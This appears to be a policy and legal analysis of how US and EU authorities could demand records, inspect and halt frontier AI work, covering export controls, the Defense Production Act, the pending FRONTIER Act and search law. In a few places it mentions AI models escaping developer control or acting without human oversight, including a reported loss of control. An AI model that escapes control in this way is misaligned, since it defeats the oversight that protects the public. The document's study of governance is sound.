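Developers also create hazardous information when they test their models. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to ask it for that help, and if it gives a dangerous answer, that answer may stay in the company's files. Outside companies or government institutes that took part in the test may also have copies.

US export rules can apply to these files even if they never leave the country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the Commerce Department controls "technology", which includes information needed to develop, produce or use a listed pathogen or toxin. Showing this information to a foreign national in San Francisco, for example, counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The State Department has stricter rules for information about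 biological agents designed or modified for military use.

The rules generally exempt published information and fundamental research, but usually not a company's confidential test results. A model trained only on public documents could still combine them into something new that the rules control.

Suppose a test team in California includes two Canadians, a Briton and a Brazilian, none of them a permanent US resident. The Commerce Department's rules would often let the developer share results with the Canadians and the Briton without a licence, because their countries belong to the Australia Group, a 43-member body that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. The developer would probably need a licence to share them with the Brazilian. If the results fell under the State Department's rules, the developer would need authorization for all four.

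Getting a licence can take a month or more, while developers often try to finish testing in a few weeks. They may respond by leaving out foreign experts or testing less. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the government for a general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Multi-year licences already exist, but they cover only named foreign recipients.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can also encourage testing. If a public model gave controlled information to foreign users, its developer might be responsible for an illegal export, so the developer has a reason to test the model first. They propose an exemption for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep their test records for government review and accept periodic audits.

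Export rules apply to transfers, so they reveal little about what a developer holds. A team made up entirely of Americans could store large numbers of dangerous answers on a server without applying for a licence, and sharing them with a Canadian might leave no government record either. The proposed exemption would be more useful for monitoring, because auditors could see what test records exist and who has had access to them.

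### Model weights

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that control over weights matters particularly for specialized biological models, because they cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. It recommends restricting the release of weights and checking where training data came from.

Some model weights are easier to monitor than other hazardous files because they are larger. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the storage system to one gigabyte an hour, the same copy takes about 42 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit would not protect a dangerous test answer, which may be only a few kilobytes and which an employee could photograph from a screen.

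The government has little information about who holds weights. In January 2025, BIS adopted a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but not to list where they keep them. Such a list would be useful only for unpublished weights, because anyone might have a copy of published ones.

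### General rules or a separate duty

The case for relying on general rules is strongest for radioactive sources. A stolen source is equally dangerous whether it came from a hospital or an AI company, and the tracking system already covers both. A separate report from the developer would mostly duplicate what the system already records. Officials would gain more from adding the name of each licensee's ultimate parent company to the existing records.

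Chemicals should also be regulated mainly through general rules. Restoring CFATS would cover many more stocks of dangerous chemicals than any law for AI developers, most of which probably have few chemicals or none. But even a restored program would miss small laboratories, and small quantities could matter more if a model can order chemical experiments. To cover these laboratories, the laboratory declaration proposed for biological work could include a line on whether the laboratory makes highly toxic compounds and whether a model can start the work without a person's approval.

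Pathogen data needs a new rule, but the rule should apply to everyone who holds it. Universities and public databases create and store much of the data, so a duty on developers alone would miss the places where a developer or a thief could get it. If every provider of Level 3 and 4 data kept access logs, officials could identify which users were developers.

The case for a separate duty is strongest for hazardous test results and unreleased weights. Developers create both, and no general regime records who has them. A developer could declare what type of information it holds, how hazardous it is, where it is stored, how many people can open it and which outside testers have copies. It would not send the government the information itself.

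Companies could reasonably object that this list would show a thief where to look. The government could reduce that risk by collecting only a summary and letting inspectors see the locations on site. A more serious objection is that the duty could discourage testing, because a developer that never tests its model has no dangerous results to declare. Congress could avoid this by requiring the tests as well, or by making the declaration a condition of the export exemption. The exemption would give developers a reason to declare their results, because it would let them work with approved foreign experts without waiting for a licence.

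## Legal powers to demand records, inspect and intervene

To enforce a duty to declare chips, laboratories or test results, officials need the power to demand records. They may also need powers to enter buildings to check that the records are accurate, and to order work to stop if they find something dangerous. A law can grant any one of these powers without the others.

American laws on dangerous materials usually let officials demand records, inspect and intervene, because they work through licences and registrations. The federal nuclear regulator can demand a company's records, inspect its radioactive sources and suspend its licence. The agencies that run the Select Agent Program have similar powers over registered laboratories. Nobody needs a licence to own AI chips in the United States, so officials have no licence to suspend and must rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

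In 2024, before the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, surveyed those laws in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It concluded that existing law cannot support a complete system for tracking and licensing advanced AI, but that several laws could support parts of one. It ranked the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers among the most promising. It considered the Select Agent Program and the American law on chemical weapons inspections less useful. Both let inspectors into buildings, but they apply to materials that most AI developers may not hold.

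### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to direct industry towards military needs. It has since widened the Act's definition of national defence, and the President can now use the Act to prepare for many kinds of emergency. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The President can also inspect premises and property, take sworn testimony, and require companies to keep records.

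Section 705 lets officials demand records from any company and enter its premises. They could ask a developer for its chips' serial numbers and then visit the data center to check them, within the limits of search law. They could not use section 705 to stop a training run. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and a maximum prison sentence of one year. The prison sentence is more likely than the fine to worry a frontier developer's executives.

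In 2024 the Commerce Department used only the power to demand information, first for its survey of AI companies and then as the basis for its proposed rule. Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether this was legal. Some argued that the Act concerns production rather than restriction, and others argued that AI is not a national emergency. LawAI finds both arguments legally dubious.

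BIS, the export-control agency, has mostly used section 705 of the Defense Production Act for industrial-base assessments, each of which describes one industry at one time. Its last assessment of the AI sector was in 1994. President Biden's 2023 order instead required companies to keep reporting indefinitely. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected to collecting such data from companies in peacetime. His objection does not bind a court, but it supports the view that the 2023 order was unusual.

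The objection is weak against a count of AI chips. The number of chips in the country, their location and their availability to the military are facts about industrial capacity, which section 705 expressly allows studies of. The objection is stronger against tests of whether a model behaves dangerously, although BIS argued that the military needs to know whether models are reliable. A single census of chips would be the safest use of the section. Its results would be out of date within months, but BIS could repeat it every year or two.

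A similar study could ask laboratories about their capacity to respond to a biological attack, which would reveal many of their DNA synthesizers. Before starting, officials would have to define the study's purpose and confirm that no other agency already had adequate data, so they would have trouble justifying questions about select agents that another agency already has on record.

The Act needs periodic renewal. LawAI's memo gives September 2025 as the expiry date, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration invoked the Act in October 2026 to spend $150 million on fuel production, so Congress had evidently extended at least part of it. In November, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers' use of 3D printing, the kind of study for which BIS usually relies on section 705. Section 705 also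 stays in effect for two years after the rest of the Act expires, though a company could still argue that during those two years the section supports only the completion of existing work.

Section 708 of the Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. Cloud providers could use such an agreement to share information about a customer that splits a training run between them. Antitrust law might otherwise discourage them from sharing it.

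Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President put government contracts ahead of others and allocate scarce goods. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory reserve chips for developers that meet safety conditions. That would come close to requiring a licence to train AI models, but LawAI considers this use unlikely. Recent administrations have rarely used the allocation power, although the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep scarce protective equipment in the country.

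### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Export-control law gives officials more ways to intervene, but only where there is a foreign connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand records from companies subject to its rules, and can search for and seize goods that it believes someone is exporting illegally. It can also temporarily bar a company from exporting without first hearing its side. These powers do not include a general right to inspect an American data center whose chips stay where they are.

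BIS can act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular transaction without a new rule. In August 2022 it used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedures for making rules and challenging them in court, which lets BIS move faster but gives companies fewer ways to contest its decisions.

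An order restricting foreign access to a model can also stop its use within the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the country. If BIS required a licence before any foreign national could use a model, the developer would have to identify every foreign user and every foreign employee without permanent residence. If it could not do that quickly, it might have to switch the model off for everyone.

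The government has already intervened in this way. In 2026 an export-control order suspended models made by Anthropic for 18 or 19 days, depending on the account. Export-control law is a poor basis for judging a model's safety. It regulates what leaves the country and who receives it. It sets no standard for how dangerous a model must be before the government may suspend it, or how safe it must be before its developer may restore it. It also generally excludes published software, so it usually wouldn't cover a developer that released a model's weights to everyone.

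The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also requires a foreign connection. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and demand reports about them. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers relied on this law.

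The law would readily apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, a case that the November 2026 export rule does not cover. Applying it to an American developer that trains on its own chips would be harder. The government might point to foreign investors, such as SoftBank in the Stargate data centers, but it would have to show that the threat came largely from abroad. Congress has also barred the President from using the law to restrict trade in informational materials such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and a developer could argue that the exception also covers a model's answers.

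The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study even if there is no foreign connection and it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and cloud partnerships. Such a study could show which companies can use whose chips. But its purpose has to be competition or consumer protection, and the commission would need a separate case before it could restrict anything.

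### Why courts may demand clear authority

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance, a rule known as the "major questions doctrine." Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that because of this doctrine and other parts of administrative law, Congress will have to pass new legislation before an agency can make developers seek approval for their models.

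Two other decisions strengthen their case. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In February 2026 it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, even though the law lets the President "regulate" imports. If a President used the same law to halt an American company's model, a court would probably read it just as closely.

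The doctrine should matter much less for reporting requirements than for orders to halt. The reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have cost companies little, so they hardly raise a question of great economic importance, but an order to switch off a model that millions of people use would. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is a less clear case because it affects valuable contracts and contradicts the Commerce Department's earlier advice.

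The type of halt also matters under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher discuss a 1990s case in which the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get a licence before publishing his encryption software. A trial court treated the software as speech. The appeal judges distinguished code that programmers can read from code that only instructs a machine. The litigation ended without a Supreme Court ruling, so the question is still open.

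Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing weights than stop its researchers from publishing a training algorithm. An order to stop using a computing cluster should be even easier to defend, because in their view the First Amendment does not cover hardware.

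New legislation would not remove every obstacle. Mark and Scher warn that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. They also recommend that regulators define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, if a company has a legal right to train until officials object, the officials will probably have to give it a hearing before or soon after they stop the training.

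### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on frontier developers, would supply some of the missing authority but leave most of the inspecting to private companies. Each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, an applicant would have to describe its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry.

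The developer would have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It could set security rules to protect trade secrets, but the verifier would have to report any rule that materially limited its work. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

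The Under Secretary could request a verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials, and could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident. Officials themselves would have no right to enter a developer's premises. If these rules had been in force on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI linked its systems to the Hugging Face intrusion, and had covered the models involved, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control by about 23 July. The Under Secretary could also have sent the verifier to examine the records of each run. But the bill does not expressly provide a power to order a developer to preserve its logs, so they could be lost if the developer's systems delete them automatically after a few weeks.

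King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that private verifiers would compete for a reputation for good work and attract experts the government could not hire. He also thinks the arrangement would last, because verifiers could change their methods without a new law. These are real advantages, but a developer choosing its own verifier may also value one that is cheap, quick and undemanding. King expects developers to avoid slow or expensive verifiers.

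The main safeguard is the threat that a verifier would lose its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved failed to control catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill would protect verifiers from claims over catastrophes unless the claim involved death or serious injury and the claimant could prove wilful misconduct. Under the November 2026 outline, the Commerce Department would eventually choose the verifiers, which would reduce the conflict of interest.

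King would also widen the group of companies that need a verifier. A start-up could spend more than $10 billion on research before it had any revenue and still not count as very large, so he would apply the requirement to any frontier developer that met either the spending or the revenue threshold. He would let a model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities bring it under the bill, regardless of how much compute its training used.

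### Emergency orders

The same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, in which the model did one of the following:

- gave help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
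- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger left no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. If the Secretary served one on 1 March and the developer asked for a hearing on 4 March, the Secretary would have to decide by 3 April. A final order issued on 3 April would run until 2 July, and the Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time on fresh findings.

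In this example, the developer would have to wait 33 days to ask a court to review the evidence, and until then it could bring only constitutional claims. The hearing officer would work for the Secretary, who would need only "adequate evidence" to uphold the order. The Secretary would have 30 days to reach a decision. Anthropic's 2026 suspension was shorter than that, so a hearing under this bill might not have helped a company in its position.

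A mistaken order could be expensive. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue from one model takes in about $110 million a day, or $4.9 billion over 45 days. That is nearly five times the property damage the bill counts as a catastrophe. The public would lose less, because many customers would switch to another model, but the potential loss is still a reason to let a judge review the evidence within the first week or two. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years.

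Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies correct problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's wording may already allow more than Fathom assumes. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, the chance of harm has to exist now, but the harm itself could be months away. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, especially if an order would cost a company billions. Congress should state which meaning it intends.

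Orders under the bill would apply to models, so the Secretary could not use one to seal a freezer of pathogens, but could forbid a developer to let its model direct experiments. An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, which could include a contract laboratory or a cloud provider. It would bind a directly owned subsidiary that did so, even if the bill's faulty definition of an affiliate excluded that company.

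The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government used another law to restrict a model for that reason, the developer could ask a court to strike down the restriction. Officials might avoid this by giving a different reason. For example, if BIS said it was suspending a model to keep foreign users from obtaining controlled technology, the developer would have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the motive.

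### The office that would run the scheme

The bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single sentence of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The Secretary could also issue an emergency order against the Under Secretary's advice. The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to pay technical experts more. The office could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of handling their disclosure statements.

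This office would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing verifiers, define which changes to a model or framework are significant, and open two reporting channels. According to King, an earlier draft gave much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing team at the Commerce Department, and authorized $100 million a year for it. King would leave regulation to other officials but wants Congress to invest heavily in the center's technical work.

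A slow office would also delay the duty to hire a verifier. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire one after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If that verifier got its licence in March 2028, developers could wait until March 2029. If the office never licensed a verifier, developers would never have to hire one.

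Representative Trahan's November outline would preserve more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. A state law that required chip inventories would presumably be more protective, but one that required faster but less detailed reports could lead to litigation. Broadband Breakfast's accounts of the outline mention neither a budget for the office nor any change to the emergency orders.

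Congress has little time left to settle these questions this year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a crowded agenda, with government funding due to run out on 11 December. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a new bill may follow Trahan's version more closely than Obernolte's.

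### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over frontier models. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's normal interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

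The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in annual turnover could therefore owe up to €1.2 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke one ordinary duty every day for a year would owe at most $365 million.

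These powers cover hardware only indirectly. The Commission can ask how much compute went into training a model, and could probably ask which cluster the provider used if it needed that to check the figure. It has no evident basis for demanding a list of all the provider's chips. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models also don't let officials enter a data center. Other European laws often grant a power of entry. The Digital Services Act, for example, lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. European legislators therefore probably left the power out of these provisions deliberately.

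The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell how it will use them. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an evaluation might come too late to catch an accident during development.

The table compares the main laws and the pending FRONTIER Act.

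| Law | Demand information | Enter and inspect | Order a halt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Yes, under section 705 | No express power over models | Must serve national defence |
| Export-control law | Yes | Records and suspected illegal exports | Exports and foreign access | Needs a foreign connection |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes, about covered transactions | No general power | Covered transactions | Needs an emergency, a threat from abroad and a foreign interest |
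| Select Agent Program | Yes | Yes, without notice | Work with listed agents | Covers only listed agents |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Access to models, not premises | Availability in the EU | Exempts most research before release |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yes | Private verifiers only | Models | Verifiers required only for the largest developers |

No single law in the table gives officials all three powers over both chips and dangerous materials. Combining the American laws would not fill this gap, because an official who obtains information for one purpose may not be free to use it for another. For example, BIS could count a developer's chips for an industrial study and then be sued for passing the results to a regulator that wanted to restrict training.

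### What a statute would need

Congress could avoid such disputes by stating the purpose in the law. It could authorize officials to find out who holds inputs that could contribute to mass harm, check those holdings, and act against an imminent danger. It should also specify which agencies may share the information, so that an inspector who finds an undeclared synthesizer in a data center can tell the officials responsible for pathogens.

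The statute would then have to define which holders it covers. For compute, it could cover any company that owns or uses more than a set number of chips together with the companies it controls, "directly or indirectly". For dangerous inputs, it could cover the same companies as well as developers of powerful biological models, which may own few chips. Universities and hospitals that hold pathogens or radioactive sources would stay under the existing rules unless one of these developers controlled them or paid for the work.

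Developers would also have to keep records of the jobs on their clusters, the people and models that ordered experiments, and the movement of dangerous materials, because declarations alone would not be enough after an incident. Keeping these records for five years would match the FRONTIER Act's period for assessment reports. Detailed network logs take up far more space, so a year might be more realistic for those. As soon as officials learn of an incident, they should be able to order a developer to stop deleting any of these records.

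Government inspectors would need a right to enter data centers and laboratories, with a warrant if the company refuses, as American law already provides for chemical weapons inspections. They could check chips without notice, but laboratory visits need more care because an untrained visitor could be exposed to a pathogen or spoil an experiment. Inspectors who already visit select-agent laboratories could lead these visits, accompanied by an engineer who can read the log of experiments that a model ordered.

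Emergency powers should include steps short of a complete halt. Officials might first order a developer to cut a model's connection to the internet or to an automated laboratory. If that failed, they could suspend the model or the training run. An order to stop laboratory work should keep freezers and ventilation running and guards on duty, because shutting down the whole building could destroy evidence or release what the laboratory was meant to contain.

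A developer should be able to challenge any suspension before an independent judge within days, though the suspension would remain in force in the meantime. The judge could review secret evidence in private. Officials would have to publish their reasons once it was safe, which would make it harder to use the power against a company that had merely displeased the government.

The office would need enough skilled staff to answer an alert at any hour. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people. The chip inspections suggested earlier would take about two more. Making 50 laboratory visits a year would take another three or so, if each visit requires three inspectors for four days, including the report. With another 30 analysts, engineers and lawyers, the office would have 40 employees. At a hypothetical $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $10 million a year, a tenth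 of what the FRONTIER Act's predecessor would have authorized for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Recruiting staff may be harder than funding their positions, because AI companies offer much higher salaries. LawAI notes that Section 703 of the Defense Production Act already lets agencies hire people outside the usual civil service process and pay them more. Congress could copy that provision. It should also avoid putting an expiry date on the whole of the new statute, so that the scheme does not lapse as the program for chemical facilities did in 2023.

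## Limits set by privacy, search law and trade secrets

Inspectors who check an AI developer's chips, logs and laboratory freezers will also learn information unrelated to safety. Delivery dates for new chips can show a competitor when to expect the next large model, and job logs can reveal training methods that took years to develop. The servers may hold customers' conversations and documents, including medical and legal ones. A laboratory's door records show when each employee came and went.

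The public wants officials to find dangers early, but has reason to fear that officials will use what they learn to punish a critic or help a favoured company. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a federal review of unreleased models that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy considers such reviews reasonable in principle, but wants officials to publish what triggers a review, how long it can last and why they reached each decision, and to keep only specific technical findings secret.

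### Inspecting a data center

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) concerned a federal law that let safety inspectors search workplaces without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing company who had turned an inspector away, but it made warrants for such inspections easy to get. An inspector does not have to show that a company has probably broken the rules, only that the inspection meets reasonable standards, and choosing companies by a neutral plan is enough to meet them.

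Some industries have less protection. In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to enter mines and quarries without a warrant, because federal rules for them were pervasive and regular. In New York v. Burger (1987), which involved a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard, the justices set three conditions for inspecting a "closely regulated" business without a warrant:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
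- the regulation would not work if inspectors needed warrants;
- the law protects owners as a warrant would, by telling them what inspections cover and limiting inspectors' choice of time, place and scope.

A data center would probably not qualify as closely regulated today. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels that year in City of Los Angeles v. Patel, a case on hotel records, because they pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little thinks the decision narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries.

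Government lawyers could argue that a frontier cluster poses such a risk, and cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. But nobody needs a licence to own AI chips, and few rules govern how an owner runs them. Congress could strengthen the argument by passing detailed rules, since Donovan v. Dewey does not require an industry to have a long history of regulation. The argument is stronger for laboratories that hold select agents, because they already face detailed rules.

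Officials would also have to show that warrants would defeat the purpose of the visit. They could point out that an operator with advance notice can bring in borrowed chips. However, as the Court noted in the Barlow's case, a judge can issue a warrant without telling the operator, so inspectors with a warrant could still arrive unannounced.

An inspector who gets a warrant before arriving gives the operator no time to hide missing chips. If the inspector arrives without one at 4 p.m., the operator refuses entry, and the inspector returns with a warrant at 10 the next morning, the operator has had 18 hours to truck in the 125 servers that would hide a loss of 1,000 chips. Congress could tell judges to issue a warrant whenever a random draw selects a declared site, much as it did for chemical weapons inspections. A random draw is a neutral plan, so it would satisfy the constitutional test as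 well as the statistical one.

The warrant would limit what the inspector can do inside. A warrant to compare serial numbers with a declared list would let the inspector open racks and read labels, but not copy files from the servers. To search for evidence of a crime, officials would need probable cause. An alarm from software that looks for hidden training runs would seldom be enough by itself, because most of these alarms would be false.

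These rules would still apply if Congress left inspections to private companies, as the FRONTIER Act would. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that drug tests carried out by private railways under federal regulations were government searches. If a federal law compelled a developer to let a verifier into its offices, the verifier would probably count as a government agent too. The bill would be easier to defend if it limited the verifier's access to what the assessment needs.

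Satellite images raise fewer legal problems. In 1986 the US Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. It suggested that using equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellites, might require one, but companies now sell satellite images to anyone. The law on infrared images is less certain, because in 2001 the Court required a warrant to measure the heat coming from a house. The Court stressed the privacy of the home, so a court would probably be more lenient about measuring heat from a data center's cooling towers.

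### Demanding a chip inventory

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city law that required hotels to keep information about their guests and show it to any police officer on demand. The Court left the duty to keep the records in place but struck down the duty to hand them over by a vote of five to four, because hotel operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it.

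According to JD Supra, an officer whom a hotel turns away can issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, and the hotel must then comply or ask for a review. The Supreme Court also let officers guard the records in the meantime if they reasonably suspect that someone will alter them. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) adds that police can still get an ordinary warrant, or act without one in an emergency.

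A law requiring chip inventories could easily meet this standard by setting a filing date and letting a developer challenge the demand before paying a penalty. A 1950 Supreme Court ruling on companies' reports to regulators would also require the demand to be relevant and reasonably specific. A request for the model, quantity, serial numbers and address of each company's chips should pass, but a request for "all records concerning AI" might not.

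Heavy daily penalties could undermine a company's right to object to a verifier's demand. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalties could reach $10 million if a judge took ten days to reject a reasonable objection, so most companies would comply without objecting. Congress could suspend the penalties while a judge considers an objection made in good faith.

After an incident, officials may not be able to wait ten days. An order to preserve computer logs reveals nothing to the government, so a judge could decide later who may read them. Until then, the order protects the logs from being altered or destroyed, just as guarding a hotel register protects its records.

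### Records held by cloud providers

A developer that rents chips leaves records with its cloud provider. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers could not use the Fourth Amendment to keep their account records from the government, because they had shared the information with the bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Two years earlier, the Court had upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. That ruling is a useful precedent for requiring cloud providers to report large customers.

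The Court later limited the doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018). It held that police generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's movements from a phone company, because these records reveal a lot about a person's life and people don't really choose to share them.

The Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had Google hand over data on phones within 150 metres of it. The justices ruled six to three that this was a search, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). They compared the location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. They also rejected the argument that obtaining data is not a search if the data covers only a short period.

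A developer's monthly total of chip-hours looks more like a bank record, because the provider creates it for billing and it shows a company's spending rather than a person's movements. The Fourth Amendment would therefore probably not require a warrant for it. Users' conversations with a chatbot are much closer to emails. After Chatrie, an official who read even a few minutes of them would probably be conducting a search. Detailed records of power and network traffic are harder to classify, because the provider makes them but they can reveal what the customer is computing.

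The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may bar a demand for records that the Constitution allows. The Act covers companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public, as most cloud providers do. The legal process officials need depends on the type of record.

| Record | What officials need |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, means of payment, length and type of service | A subpoena |
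| Other customer records, probably including chip-hours and power use | A court order based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation, or a warrant |
| Stored files, model weights and conversations | In practice, a warrant |

A regulator conducting a routine survey could not get the court order needed to obtain customers' chip-hours from cloud providers, because that order requires a criminal investigation. Providers could not volunteer the figures either. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids them to give customer records to the government, with exceptions for customers who consent and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A government office that wanted every provider's totals, to check for developers splitting training runs across providers, would therefore need a new law or a consent clause in each customer's contract.

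The Act lets providers give private organisations customer records, but not the contents of files and messages. An independent auditor could collect the chip-hour totals and tell officials only that one customer had passed the threshold. A court might see this as a way around the Act if the government had set up the auditor for that purpose, so Congress should expressly authorise the arrangement.

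After an incident, officials could use the Act to require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 on request, while they seek a court order. This would cover logs at a cloud company but not necessarily those of a developer that runs its own chips.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and some companies argue that it also limits reporting requirements. Courts are most lenient toward rules that require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products, a standard that comes from Zauderer, a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising. A stricter standard, intermediate scrutiny, requires the government to show that a rule directly serves a substantial interest without reaching much further than necessary.

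In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law under the stricter standard. The law required drug makers that raised certain prices by at least 10% in a year to report prices, costs and profits to the state and explain the increase. Judge Bea dissented over several of these requirements, including the explanation, but accepted the duty to report prices and sales revenue. This suggests that even a sceptical judge might accept a duty to report the number of chips.

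The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they concerned products on sale. A developer could argue that its own reports are different, since it may never sell access to the model it trains on a cluster. The government could reply that a private filing about equipment has little to do with speech of any kind. The government's argument seems stronger, because regulators have long collected such facts from factories and banks.

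Questions that ask for opinions are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 the same court found that X, the social media company, was likely to win its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Asking a company to explain whether its model is politically biased would carry more of this risk than asking how many chips it has and where, which carries little.

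The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade group that lost the Oregon case, asked the Supreme Court to review it. PhRMA (2026) objects that the ruling applies only intermediate scrutiny to every reporting requirement about particular products, and lets a state justify such a requirement merely by wanting to correct "information asymmetries". If the Court adopted the group's view, many reporting laws outside AI would also be in doubt.

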